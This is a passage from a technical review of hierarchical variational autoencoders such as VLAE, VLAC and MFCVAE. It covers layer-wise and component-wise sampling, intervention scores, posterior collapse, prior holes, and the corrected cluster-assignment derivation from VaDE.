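where $H$ is the entropy and $\rho_i$ gives less weight to latent variables that carry little information. A latent variable that matters for just one factor gets full marks, and one that matters equally for all of them gets none. Chen and colleagues computed the score once for the large-scale factors (wall, floor and cube hue, angle and size) and once for the four micro-level hues.

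The layered models generally scored higher on both. Box plots show the results, pooled across values of β and random starts. The advantage was greatest for fine detail, where even small layered networks separated the micro-level hues better than large single-layer ones. Chen and colleagues argue that under a strong KL penalty, a single layer uses its capacity for factors that affect many pixels at the expense of the small squares, whereas separate layers leave capacity for small details. The gap widened as β grew, although at β = 20 latent variables began to collapse in the layered models as well.

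Stronger dependence made the factors harder to separate. All the models separated the micro-level hues best in Boxhead 3, where these hues are least tied to the large square, even though the models fitted the data best in Boxhead 1.

These results are evidence that layers help keep small details from being lost, both in a stack and in a ladder with an independent prior. They are weaker evidence that the models learned the hierarchy, because the score depends on how well a model keeps the four small squares apart, not on where it stores them. A model could score well with the large square's hue in layer 1 and the small squares' hues in layer 3, the reverse of the true arrangement. Chen and colleagues leave better measures of hierarchical relationships to future work.

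## Sampling one layer at a time

The layers of a ladder model are not labeled, so researchers have to run an experiment to find out what each one encodes. In the usual experiment, layer-wise sampling, they change a single layer and compare the resulting images. This tests the first premise of interpretability, that each layer controls one attribute, and it produces most of the images researchers cite as evidence for that premise.

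### The procedure

1. Encode an image to get a code for every layer, or draw every layer from the prior.
2. Choose layer $\ell$ and hold all the other layers at their current values. These values are the context.
3. Draw several new values of $z_\ell$ from its prior.
4. Decode each new value together with the context.
5. Compare the images and note what changed and what stayed the same.

In symbols, the $k$-th image is

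$$\hat x^{(k)} = g\big(z_1, \dots, z_\ell^{(k)}, \dots, z_L\big), \qquad z_\ell^{(k)} \sim p(z_\ell)$$

where $g$ is the decoder's mean image. Because a ladder's layers are independent in the prior, step 3 is the same in every context.

A sweep is more systematic than redrawing. It moves one latent variable through evenly spaced values, often from $-3$ to $3$, and holds every other variable fixed, including those in the same layer. This can reveal whether strokes thicken steadily as the variable grows, which a handful of random draws may not. But a sweep shows rare values as often as common ones. Half of the range from $-3$ to $3$ lies beyond $\pm 1.5$, where a standard Gaussian puts only 13% of its draws. Redrawing samples values in proportion to their probability, but it changes all the variables in a layer at once, so it can't show which of them caused a change in the image. The two methods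 produce similar-looking figures. *Progressive Learning and Disentanglement of Hierarchical Representations* (Li, Murkute and colleagues, 2020), which introduced pro-VLAE, warns in a caption that its rows of images come from redrawing and not from a sweep.

### What the layers of VLAE and VLAC appeared to hold

Zhao and colleagues combined the two methods on MNIST. Their VLAE had three layers of two latent variables each, so they could lay out a layer's whole code on a flat grid. They swept one layer across its grid and drew the other two layers at random. On SVHN and CelebA, they used four layers, redrew one from the prior and held the other three fixed. They described the layers as follows.

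| Layer | MNIST | SVHN | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stroke width | Colour scheme | Ambient colour |
| 2 | Digit width and tilt | Shape variations of the same digit | Skin and hair colour |
| 3 | Mostly digit identity | Digit identity | Face identity |
| 4 | (no fourth layer) | General structure | Pose and general structure |

The MNIST result is the most convincing because one side of the layer-2 grid held narrow digits and the other side wide ones, whichever digits the other layers produced. On SVHN, resampling layer 3 gave different digits in a similar style. On CelebA, resampling layer 1 changed the colour of the surroundings but not the details of the person.

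The order of the layers only loosely matches human ideas of abstraction. The deepest layer encodes identity on MNIST, but on SVHN and CelebA it encodes pose or layout, and identity is in the second-deepest layer. Few people would consider the angle of a head more abstract than the person's identity. Colour also takes up two layers on CelebA, which counts as a separation only if ambient colour and skin colour are different attributes. Zhao and colleagues judged these results by eye and reported no measurements of how much each attribute changed.

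Willetts and colleagues ran the same experiment on VLAC, trained on SVHN with 1, 5, 50 and 1 components in layers 1 to 4. They encoded one image, then resampled each layer in turn from its mixture prior by picking a component at random and drawing a code from it. Component-wise sampling instead stays within one chosen component, to show what a single cluster represents. The digit changed mostly when they resampled layer 3. They expected this because layer 3 had also changed the digit in a plain VLAE, which is why they gave that layer 50 components. The samples are evidence that the same layer still controlled the digit after clusters were added, but weaker evidence that someone without the earlier VLAE results would have known which layer to examine.

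### What a change in the image proves

If redrawing layer 2 changes the image, the decoder's output depends on layer 2 in that context. This conclusion is causal because nothing else differed between the two images. A probe can't support it because a probe only predicts an attribute from the codes. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a probe can score well on information the decoder ignores.

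*Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays* (Leeb, Bauer and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a β-VAE with 24 latent variables, trained on 3DShapes. A prediction-based score linked variable 4 to the object's scale, but changing the codes directly showed that variable 20 was the main control of scale and variable 4 merely varied with it.

The conclusion applies only to one layer in one context. Another layer might change the same attribute, the effect might differ for another image, and the observer might have misnamed the attribute.

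### One context is not enough

Suppose a model has two layers with one latent variable each, both standard Gaussian in the prior, and its decoder produces a single pixel of brightness

$$x = z_1 \cdot z_2$$

If $z_2$ is held at 0, every redraw of $z_1$ gives $x = 0$, and layer 1 appears to have no effect. If $z_2$ is held at 2, the same redraws give the brightness a standard deviation of 2, and layer 1 appears to be the main control. If $z_2$ is held at $-2$, raising $z_1$ darkens the pixel instead of brightening it. About 8% of contexts have $z_2$ within 0.1 of zero, where layer 1 appears to have little or no effect.

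The remedy is to repeat the experiment in many contexts and average the size of the change. Averaging the change itself would fail here, because the brightening and the darkening cancel. If $z_1'$ is the new value, half the mean squared change is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(z_1' z_2 - z_1 z_2)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}[z_2^2] = 1$$

which correctly shows that layer 1 matters. Layer 2 also scores 1, and so does the total variance of the pixel. The two scores add up to twice the variance because all of the variation comes from the layers in combination. No sentence of the form "layer 1 controls brightness and layer 2 controls something else" is true of this model, however many samples one looks at.

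An average context can be the worst choice. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility* starts its sweeps from the mean of the training codes. In the toy model, that mean is $z_1 = z_2 = 0$, where neither variable has any effect.

Latent variables also interact in real models. In the β-VAE that Leeb and colleagues examined, variables 16 and 22 jointly encoded the floor's hue. The encoded images formed ten clusters in the plane of these two variables, one for each hue, though the model had no mixture prior. Sweeping variable 16 while holding variable 22 fixed follows a single line through that plane and may miss several hues.

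Leeb and colleagues propose a score that averages over contexts. Starting from a code $z$, they replace variable $j$ with a fresh value to get $z'$, decode both codes, and encode the two images again. Writing $h_k$ for variable $k$ after this round trip, they compute

$$M_{jk}^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,|h_k(z') - h_k(z)|^2\,\big]$$

When $j = k$, a score near 1 means that the encoder recovers the new value from the image, and a score near 0 means that it can't detect the change. When $j \neq k$, a large score means that changing one variable also affects another. Replacing a whole layer at once would give the equivalent score for layers. The method needs no labels, but it misses any change that the encoder doesn't detect.

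### An empty layer passes the wrong test

A layer whose redraws change nothing in any context has probably collapsed, but it can be mistaken for a working layer. If a researcher redraws layer 1 and the image always shows the same digit, the layer may encode style but not the digit, or it may encode nothing. An observer may also credit the layer with some fine detail after looking at a grid of nearly identical images.

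Li, Murkute and colleagues trained a three-layer pro-VLAE on 3DShapes and found that one layer was empty. They estimated the mutual information between the images and each layer, which is the amount of information a layer's code gives about which image produced it. Layer 3 carried 6.94 nats, layer 2 carried 6.07 and layer 1 carried 0.00. The total was 13.02 nats, and identifying one of 480,000 equally common images takes $\ln 480{,}000 \approx 13.08$ nats, so the upper two layers already held almost all the information needed. An ordinary VLAE with the same layers carried 4.41, 4.69 and 5.01 nats in layers 3, 2 and 1. It used every layer, but sweeps showed that colour was spread over several of them and sometimes mixed with the object's scale.

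A cheaper check is the KL penalty that training already computes for each layer. According to *Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders* (2018), its average over the data splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z_\ell|x)\,\|\,p(z_\ell))\big] = I(x; z_\ell) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_\ell)\,\|\,p(z_\ell)\big)$$

Here $I(x; z_\ell)$ is the mutual information and $q(z_\ell)$ is the aggregate posterior, the distribution of codes across the whole dataset. Neither part can be negative, so a penalty of zero means the layer carries no information. In the toy model, this check would distinguish a collapsed layer 1 from one that works but is in an unlucky context.

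Collapse also depends on the variance of the decoder's noise, which researchers often set by hand. In *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show that the model collapses when this variance exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, which is the variance in the direction where the data vary most. Beyond that threshold, the decoder can treat all the differences between images as noise. VLAE and VLAC both fix the decoder's variance in advance. However, the threshold describes the collapse of the whole code and does not predict which layer of a ladder will collapse first. Collapse can also be partial, as *λ-VAE* (2026) notes.

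### Codes that no image produces

Step 3 draws new values from the prior, but the decoder was trained only on codes from the encoder. A hole is a region where the prior puts many draws and the encoder puts almost none. *Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders* reports that such mismatches are common in trained models and that the decoder typically turns codes from holes into images unlike the data. An observer might mistake a strange image from a hole for an attribute of the layer, when it only shows how the decoder behaves on unfamiliar input.

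The KL penalty does not rule out holes. *D2C* (2021) gives an example in which a Gaussian prior is cut into many regions of equal probability and the encoder uses only half of them. If the encoder's codes are twice as dense as the prior in those regions, the divergence from the prior is only $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, yet half of all draws from the prior land where the decoder has never been trained. A heavier KL penalty shrinks the holes, as *Learning Energy-based Variational Latent Prior for VAEs* (2025) reports, but it also pushes layers towards collapse. Better optimisation may not help either, since *Characterizing and Avoiding Problematic Global Optima of Variational Autoencoders* (2020) shows that both collapse and mismatch can occur at the best possible value of the training objective.

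Ladder models have a further version of the problem, because each layer can match its prior while combinations of layers don't. Measurements by Li, Murkute and colleagues suggest how strongly the layers depend on each other. On MNIST, VLAE's layers 3, 2 and 1 separately carried 8.28, 8.89 and 7.86 nats, about 25 in total, but only 11.04 together. The encoder adds independent noise to each layer, so the excess of 14 nats equals the dependence between layers in the aggregate posterior, which the prior assumes is zero.

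Li, Murkute and colleagues interpret this excess as entangled information, but some of it may come from the precision of the codes. A code precise enough to pick out one image from 70,000 carries about 11 nats whatever it records, so precise layers would share information even if each recorded a different attribute. Either way, resampling one layer while holding the others fixed produces combinations that the encoder rarely or never makes.

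One way to avoid holes within a layer is to take the new value from another encoded image, in effect swapping a layer between two images. Swapping can still produce unfamiliar combinations of layers. Leeb and colleagues' round trip can detect these, since a code that changes a lot when it is decoded and encoded again probably lies in a hole.

*Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models* (2025) reports that some latent variables spread much less than the prior, with standard deviations far below 1. It therefore replaces the fixed sweep range of $-3$ to $3$ with a range from 1.5 times the smallest value to 1.5 times the largest in a batch of 128 images. This range is closer to the data, though its ends still lie outside the data. Sweeps in layers with a mixture prior need more care, because a straight path from one component to another crosses a region of low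 prior probability. Redrawing from the mixture mostly avoids this region.

### Averages hide what the model never recorded

Published samples often show the decoder's mean image, as those of Willetts and colleagues do. Showing the mean is sensible with a fixed-variance Gaussian decoder, because a full random draw would only add noise of the same variance to every pixel. But the mean can hide real variation in the data.

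If a fifth of all 7s have a crossbar and no layer encodes which ones, the decoder minimizes squared error by drawing a bar at a fifth of full strength on every 7. Someone who redraws each layer in turn will see the same faint bar throughout and may wrongly conclude that crossbars don't vary in the data, when the model has treated the variation as noise. Comparing original images with their reconstructions guards against this mistake, because an attribute that disappears in reconstruction is unlikely to be encoded in any layer.

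### Who names the attribute

People chose the names in the table above by looking at grids, and even one group's names can be inconsistent. Zhao and colleagues call layer 3 on SVHN "digit identity" in a caption and "digit context" in the main text. Selection is also a problem. For CelebA, Li, Murkute and colleagues swept variables in each of four layers and found, among other attributes, gender in layer 4, a smile in layer 3, wavy hair in layer 2 and eye shadow in layer 1. They state that they chose these variables as examples with clear meanings, so the pictures show that some variables are interpretable, but not what share of them are.

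Researchers can measure the effects of a sweep instead of judging them by eye. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility* extracts physical quantities from each generated driving scenario and correlates them with the position in the sweep. It also fits polynomials to the response, because a correlation misses some strong effects, such as a quantity that falls and then rises again. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) measures how every output feature responds to each latent variable, and matches the variables across separate runs before combining the results.

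Sampling one layer at a time works well when the output features have names, as table columns do. Individual pixels have no names, so image models need a classifier to score the decoded images for digit, colour or style. The classifier can err on blurry images unlike those it was trained on, but its scores don't depend on whether the researcher hopes to find a digit layer. A researcher can also write down a layer's name before testing it on new contexts, and report the results for every layer, including those without obvious names.

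### Interventions measured across many models

Two studies have quantified sweeps for dozens of trained models. Neither includes a model with several layers of latent variables, so they test the method but not ladder models.

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, trained six types of model on five image datasets, with three random starts each, for a total of 90 runs. The "levels" are four places to intervene. They changed one attribute of the input and traced the effect through the encoder. They swept each latent variable from $-3$ to $3$. They copied the activations of single neurons from one image's run into another's. Finally, they estimated how much of an attribute's effect passes through each part of the encoder. The sweeps yield a score called causal effect strength,

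$$\mathrm{CES}(i) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\|g(z) - g(\tilde z_i)\|^2\big]$$

where $\tilde z_i$ is the code with variable $i$ changed.

On two datasets, models with larger average effects separated the factors less cleanly. On 3DShapes, moving from a standard model to a β-VAE raised DCI disentanglement from 0.669 to 0.805 but lowered the average effect from 22.8 to 18.8. On dSprites, a set of simple black-and-white shapes, disentanglement rose from 0.100 to 0.305 and the effect fell from 8.2 to 5.0. Across model types, the correlation between the two scores was $-0.98$ on 3DShapes and $-0.95$ on dSprites, based on at most five points each. It was not significant on CelebA or on SmallNORB, a set of greyscale photographs of toys. Roy and colleagues conclude that the trade-off held in every dataset, but their own figures contradict this. The narrower result is still a useful warning that the grid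 with the most dramatic changes may come from the more entangled model.

The study also shows that a sweep can have almost no effect on a working model. VQ-VAE rounds its codes to codebook entries, so small changes to a code often don't change what the decoder receives. The average effect of a sweep on dSprites was 0.166, compared with 8.2 for the standard model, even though VQ-VAE reconstructed the images best. A suitable intervention would swap one codebook entry for another.

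The opposite error, counting a collapsed variable as active, also appears. Roy and colleagues counted a variable as active if its effect exceeded 1.0. By that standard, all ten variables of the β-VAE on dSprites were active, including one that scored 1.06. Yet some of the ten had a KL penalty close to zero, the usual sign of collapse.

In their next study, *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) sweep each variable three effective standard deviations either side of its mean for the given input. The effective standard deviation, $\sigma_{\text{eff}}$, is either the spread of the variable's means over the dataset or the typical noise around each mean, whichever is larger. If the decoder is roughly linear, a fixed sweep overstates the effect by a factor of $1/\sigma_{\text{eff}}$, which is ten when $\sigma_{\text{eff}} = 0.1$.

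They describe such values as common under a strong KL penalty, but this seems inconsistent with the penalty's effect, which is to pull each variable's codes toward the standard Gaussian prior. When the codes match the prior, the variance of the means and the variance of the noise add up to 1. The larger of the two is then at least 0.5, and $\sigma_{\text{eff}}$ is at least about 0.7 if the noise is similar for all inputs. A tenfold correction is needed only for variables whose codes are far from the prior.

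Roy and colleagues used the new score to compared five types of model on dSprites and four datasets of tabular records, again with three random starts, for 75 runs. The β-VAE did worst on Adult, a table of census data on income. Its average effect was 0.0003, compared with 0.078 for the standard model, and its reconstruction error was 0.951, compared with 0.477. The error was the same to three decimals in all three runs, as one would expect if the decoder returned nearly the same average record for every input. On dSprites, the β-VAE's average effect was only about a fifth lower than the standard model's (0.133 against 0.168), and it reconstructed almost as well. A penalty that does little harm on one kind of data can leave the code with almost no information on another, at least at β = 4, the only setting they tried.

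Across all 75 models, the effect had a correlation of $-0.886$ with reconstruction error. Roy and colleagues argue that the penalty weakens the effect by worsening reconstruction, and that reconstruction error is therefore not a confounder. Either way, a weak response to a sweep may only mean that the model fits badly, so reconstruction error should be reported with every response score.

The evidence that tabular models are less modular than image models is weaker than the abstract suggests. Modularity is high when different groups of input features, such as demographics and employment, affect different latent variables. In the abstract, modularity is about 50% lower for tables than for images, but the averages in the results are 0.092 for tables and 0.125 for images, a difference of about a quarter. When Roy and colleagues assigned the features to groups at random, the average over all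 models fell only from 0.099 to 0.080, so most of the score would have appeared under any grouping.

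## Giving each layer its own clusters

Resampling a whole layer can show that it controls the digit, but checking whether its clusters match individual digits requires sampling them one at a time. VLAC and MFCVAE make this possible by replacing the single Gaussian in a ladder layer with a mixture. They differ mainly in how they assign an image to a component. VLAC trains a network to predict the component, while MFCVAE calculates it from the latent code.

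### VLAC's prior and encoder

VLAC keeps VLAE's ladder and changes the prior. To generate an image, the model picks a component $c_\ell$ in each layer, draws a code $z_\ell$ from that component, and decodes all the codes together:

$$p(x, z, c) = p(x|z_1, \dots, z_L) \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} p(c_\ell)\, \mathcal{N}(z_\ell;\, \mu_{c_\ell}, \sigma_{c_\ell}^2 I), \qquad p(c_\ell) = \frac{1}{K_\ell}$$

The researcher chooses the number of components $K_\ell$ for each layer. All the components in a layer are equally likely, and the component selected in one layer does not affect which is selected in another. A layer with $K_\ell = 1$ has no clusters, and if every layer has $K_\ell = 1$, the model is an ordinary VLAE.

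For each layer, the encoder outputs a probability for every component, $q(c_\ell|x)$, and a Gaussian over codes that depends on the component. It also passes the component from each layer to the next:

$$h_1 = g_1(x), \qquad h_\ell = g_\ell(h_{\ell-1}, c_{\ell-1}), \qquad z_\ell \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\ell(h_\ell, c_\ell),\, \sigma_\ell^2(h_\ell, c_\ell)\big)$$

An image's code in layer 3 can therefore change with the component picked in layer 2, even though the two layers are independent under the prior.

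Willetts and colleagues trained four-layer models on SVHN with clusters either in layer 3 alone ($K = [1, 1, 50, 1]$) or in layers 2 and 3 ($K = [1, 5, 50, 1]$), so at least half of the layers had no clusters. The main MFCVAE models have two layers, both with clusters, and Falck and colleagues leave larger numbers to future work. The evidence for layered clusters thus comes from models with at most two layers that have clusters.

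### The objective, term by term

VLAC's training objective is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - \sum_{\ell} \mathbb{E}_q\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_\ell|x, c_{\le \ell})\,\|\,p(z_\ell|c_\ell)\big)\Big] - \sum_{\ell} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(c_\ell|x)\,\|\,p(c_\ell)\big)$$

where $c_{\le \ell}$ stands for the components in layers 1 to $\ell$. The reconstruction term works as in any variational autoencoder. The middle term is a code penalty, which grows as the encoder's Gaussian moves away from the chosen component. The last term is a component penalty, which grows as the encoder becomes more confident about the component. Complete confidence costs $\ln 50 \approx 3.9$ nats in layer 3 and $\ln 5 \approx 1.6$ nats in layer 2, while equal probabilities for all components cost nothing.

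The code penalty usually encourages clustering more than the component penalty seems to discourage it. Suppose a latent variable has two equally likely components, $\mathcal{N}(-2, 1)$ and $\mathcal{N}(2, 1)$, and the encoder places an image at 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the encoder picks the component centered at 2, the code penalty is 1.8 nats and the component penalty is 0.7, for a total of 2.5. If it gives both components equal probability, the component penalty falls to zero, but the average code penalty rises to 5.8.

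Codes gather in groups because the mixture prior lowers the penalty for codes near a component's centre and raises it for codes between components. Under a standard Gaussian prior, the penalty would be 3.8 nats for this image and 1.8 for an image at 0. Under the mixture, the penalty for the image at 0 rises to 3.8. The formula contains nothing about digits or colours, so the groups that form are those that best reduce the penalties without harming reconstruction.

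### Picking a component during training

Training adjusts the encoder by following gradients, so a small change in the encoder's outputs must produce a small change in the objective. Picking a component breaks this requirement, because a small change in probability either leaves the pick unchanged or switches it to another component. Summing over every combination of components would avoid picking, but VLAC's codes depend on the components, so with five clusters in one layer and fifty in another, each image would need $5 \times 50 = 250$ passes through the decoder.

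Willetts and colleagues instead used a smooth approximation, the Gumbel-Softmax trick. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, start from an exact way to sample a category. It draws a random number $u_k$ between 0 and 1 for each component, computes the noise $g_k = -\ln(-\ln u_k)$, and picks the component with the largest value of $\ln q_k + g_k$, where $q_k$ is the component's predicted probability. They then replace the pick with a set of weights:

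$$w_k = \frac{\exp\big((\ln q_k + g_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j} \exp\big((\ln q_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the weights come to selecting a single component. If the predicted probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12 and the noise is the same for both, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12 at $\tau = 1$, about 0.98 and 0.02 at $\tau = 0.5$, and almost exactly 1 and 0 at $\tau = 0.1$. Low temperatures make the gradients noisy, while high temperatures give the networks a blend of components instead of one. Jang and colleagues therefore start with a high temperature and lower it during training, but not to zero.

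This makes training practical but introduces some bias, because the networks learn from blends of components that don't occur when the model picks a single one. Falck and colleagues argue that the bias compounds when discrete variables depend on one another, and that the method becomes unstable with many components. They designed MFCVAE to train without this method.

### Calculating the component from the code

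MFCVAE's encoder outputs only a Gaussian over codes for each layer, $q(z_\ell|x)$. The component probabilities then follow from the prior by Bayes' rule, as in VaDE. For the two components above, the one centred at 2 has probability

$$\frac{e^{-(z-2)^2/2}}{e^{-(z+2)^2/2} + e^{-(z-2)^2/2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-4z}}$$

which is about 0.88 for a code of 0.5.

MFCVAE's objective has the same three kinds of term as VLAC's, but they take much less computation. The decoder uses only the codes, and the codes don't depend on the components, so each image needs one decoder pass. On SVHN, MFCVAE has 200 components in one layer and 50 in the other, so it evaluates 250 Gaussian densities instead of decoding 10,000 combinations.

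The calculation also makes MFCVAE's clusters easier to check, because anyone who has the code and the prior can recompute the assignment. VLAC predicts the component with a separate network, which can assign an image to one component while the code lies closer to another. The code penalty discourages such mismatches but doesn't rule them out.

The main models had the following settings:

| Dataset | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
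|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5 latent variables, 25 components; mainly stroke width | 5 latent variables, 25 components; digit |
| 3DShapes | 20 latent variables, 60 components; object shape | 2 latent variables, 20 components; floor or wall colour |
| SVHN | 22 latent variables, 200 components; digit | 7 latent variables, 50 components; background colour |

Falck and colleagues trained the layers progressively, starting with the deepest. For 3DShapes, they used two subsets of 4,800 images in which shape, scale and orientation varied. The only colour that varied was the floor's in the first subset and the wall's in the second, so the model never had to separate one part's colour from another's. Every layer that encodes a labelled attribute has more components than the attribute has values. On SVHN, for example, the ten digits share 200 components.

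### How to read a component probability

A probability near one half means two components explain the code about equally well. In the example, every code between $-0.1$ and $0.1$ gives the component at 2 a probability between 0.40 and 0.60. About 1% of draws from this prior fall in that range. If a researcher labels each image with its most likely component, a code of 0.02 gets the same label as a code of 2, even though the two components are almost equally likely for the code of 0.02.

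The label is also less informative for such an image. The decoder receives the code but not the label, so a code halfway between a cluster of 4s and a cluster of 9s may produce a shape that is not clearly either digit. Falck and colleagues compute each image's label from a single random code, so encoding a borderline image twice may give different labels.

Wei and Sun (2026), in *PDGMM-VAE*, derive how the KL penalty acts on codes under a mixture prior. Each component pulls the code's mean towards its centre. The pull is proportional to the component's probability and to the distance between the mean and the centre, and inversely proportional to the component's variance. If the encoder adds little noise, the net pull on a code at 0.5 in the example is about 1.0 towards 2. At 0 the two pulls cancel, but if a code moves slightly to either side, the net pull moves it further that way. So if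 an image's code remains near the middle after training, the decoder probably can't reconstruct that image well from either cluster. This fits Jiang and colleagues' plot of VaDE's codes for handwritten digits, in which they found most of the wrongly clustered images at the borders between clusters.

A probability near 1 can also be misleading. A code of 10 belongs to the component at 2 with a probability of almost 1, yet it lies eight standard deviations from that component's centre. The probability is relative to the available components, so it can be high for a very unusual image that is much closer to one component than to the others. It therefore helps to check the prior density at the code as well.

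A confident assignment also doesn't show that the cluster is a real category. *Target-Aware State-Adaptive p-Dirichlet Graph Neural Regression for Non-Invasive Body-Composition Estimation* (2026), which uses a mixture model on medical data, warns against treating components as clinically distinct groups without independent evidence. The same caution applies to a cluster of images that someone has named "warm colours".

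### Why VaDE's extra term does not vanish

MFCVAE's assignments rest on the correction of VaDE's derivation. For a single layer, the objective is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(c|x)\,\|\,p(c|z)\big)\Big]$$

Only the last term depends on $q(c|x)$, so the best assignment minimises that term. Jiang and colleagues proposed setting it to zero, which requires $q(c|x) = p(c|z)$. But $q(c|x)$ is a single set of probabilities for each image, while $p(c|z)$ changes with every code $z$ that the encoder might draw for that image.

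Suppose the encoder places an image at 0 or at 1 with equal probability. The component at 2 then has probability 0.50 if the image is placed at 0 and 0.98 if it is placed at 1. No single probability equals both, so the term can't be zero.

Falck and colleagues' single-layer theorem gives the true minimum. For any distribution of codes $q(z|x)$, the best assignment is

$$\pi(c) = \frac{\exp\big(\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(c|z)]\big)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{c=1}^{K} \exp\big(\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(c|z)]\big)$$

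and the term's smallest value is $-\log Z$. The proof is short. Since $q(c|x)$ doesn't vary with the code, the average over codes applies only to $\log p(c|z)$, and the term becomes

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(c|x)\,\|\,\pi(c)\big) - \log Z$$

The divergence is zero when $q(c|x) = \pi(c)$, and $Z$ doesn't depend on $q(c|x)$. $Z$ is never above 1, because it is a sum of geometric means of the component probabilities, and a geometric mean can't exceed the ordinary average. It equals 1 only when every code gives the same probabilities.

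In the example, the penalty is smallest, at 0.23 nats, when the component at 2 is assigned a probability of 0.88. Jiang and colleagues' appendix ends with a different formula, the plain average of $p(c|z)$, which gives a probability of 0.74 and a penalty of 0.30 nats.

The error may have gone unnoticed because VaDE draws one code per image at each training step, which makes the estimated term zero. Falck and colleagues add that VaDE's original program computes all the terms of the objective anyway.

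The correction gives the best assignment for training, but the plain average of $p(c|z)$ may be better for interpreting the clusters. In these models, the component affects the image only through the code. If the encoder matched the exact distribution of codes for an image, the average would therefore be the model's actual probability that the image came from that component. In the example, the average is 0.74, so the optimal training assignment of 0.88 overstates the confidence. The two values are close when an image's codes all lie well inside one cluster. They differ most near the borders, where a reader most needs to know how uncertain the model is.

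### Assignments in several layers

The multi-layer theorem covers models whose layers are independent, both in the prior and in the encoder's distribution of codes. The best joint assignment is then the product of the best assignments for the separate layers:

$$q(c_1, \dots, c_L|x) = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \pi_\ell(c_\ell)$$

The minimum of the extra term is $-\sum_\ell \log Z_\ell$. The proof repeats the single-layer argument with one more step. Because the prior is independent across layers, $p(c|z)$ is a product of one factor per layer, and its logarithm is a sum. Averaging this sum and exponentiating the result gives a product again. The independence of an image's cluster assignments therefore follows from the rest of the model, and Falck and colleagues did not have to assume it.

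A more general theorem covers models whose layers depend on each other. The formula is the same, but $Z$ runs over every combination of components, of which the SVHN model would have 10,000. This is one practical reason to put clusters in a ladder instead of a stack.

The product makes assignments easy to read one layer at a time, because the probability that an image belongs to both a cluster of 3s and a cluster of thin strokes is the two separate probabilities multiplied together. However, the model can't represent linked uncertainty, such as when an image could be a slanted 1 or an upright 7 but not a slanted 7. The independence comes from the model's design, so it can't show whether the attributes are independent in the data.

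### Sampling from one component

In component-wise sampling, a researcher picks a layer and a component, draws codes from that component's Gaussian, supplies codes for the other layers, and decodes them all into images. If the component represents the digit 3, all the images should show a 3.

Willetts and colleagues did this for the SVHN model with clusters in layers 2 and 3. They drew one code for each of the other layers and kept it fixed, then made a column of images for every component. The fifty columns for layer 3 mostly corresponded to particular digits, while the five for layer 2 differed in colour temperature. These results are encouraging for a model trained without labels, though the researchers judged the columns by eye. Like slant, colour temperature is continuous, so the boundaries between its clusters may be largely arbitrary.

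Their single-layer model also had 50 components, and its networks matched those used for layer 3 of VLAC, but its samples mixed class, colour and style. This suggests that VLAC's other layers help by capturing information that would otherwise end up in the digit clusters.

The procedure itself partly creates the contrast between the two sets of images. In VLAC's columns, the codes of the other layers are fixed, so any colour stored in them can't vary. The single-layer model has no other layers to fix, so its samples show every kind of variation at once. VLAC's columns are still evidence that changing the layer-3 component changes the digit and leaves most of the colour alone, but they don't show whether a component keeps its digit when the other layers change.

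Falck and colleagues used a stricter procedure in which they drew a new code for the other layer for every image. Everything except the chosen component varies, so an attribute that stays constant across a row must come from that component. On MNIST, rows for a digit cluster showed one digit in different stroke widths, and rows for a style cluster showed different digits in one style. On 3DShapes, fixing a wall-colour cluster kept the wall colour while the shape, scale and orientation varied. The pattern was weaker on SVHN.

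Two choices may make some of these pictures look better than the clusters are. The main figures show only the ten clusters with the highest average assignment probability. The rest appear in the appendix, and on SVHN their image quality is lower. For 3DShapes and SVHN, Falck and colleagues also multiplied the variance of each component by 0.3 before sampling. For a single latent variable, about 0.03% of draws then fall more than two original standard deviations from the centre, instead of 4.6%, so those rows show typical members of each cluster and almost no borderline cases. The MNIST samples used the full variance, so they are stronger evidence.

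A cluster that always produced the same image would look perfectly consistent, so variety matters too. Falck and colleagues measured variety with LPIPS, which uses a trained network to score how different images look. On MNIST, MFCVAE's samples scored 0.116 and real images scored 0.112. On SVHN, MFCVAE's samples scored 0.182 and VaDE's scored 0.187, both less varied than the real images, which scored 0.227.

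### The number of components

A component's meaning also depends on how many components there are. Jiang and colleagues trained VaDE on MNIST with 7 and with 14 components. The 7-component model grouped 4s with 9s and 3s with 8s, while the 14-component model split some digits by style, such as fat and thin 0s or upright and slanted 1s. Extra components in a digit layer can therefore capture style, which a layered model is supposed to represent in another layer.

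Equal weights make this more likely, because nothing then favors leaving a component unused. VLAC fixes its weights to be equal, as does MFCVAE on 3DShapes and SVHN. In *VampPrior Unleashed*, Stirn, Rajagopal and colleagues (2026) study a prior whose components come from running the encoder on a set of learned example inputs. On artificial data with three well-separated groups, models with 40 equally weighted components used all 40 and split each group arbitrarily.

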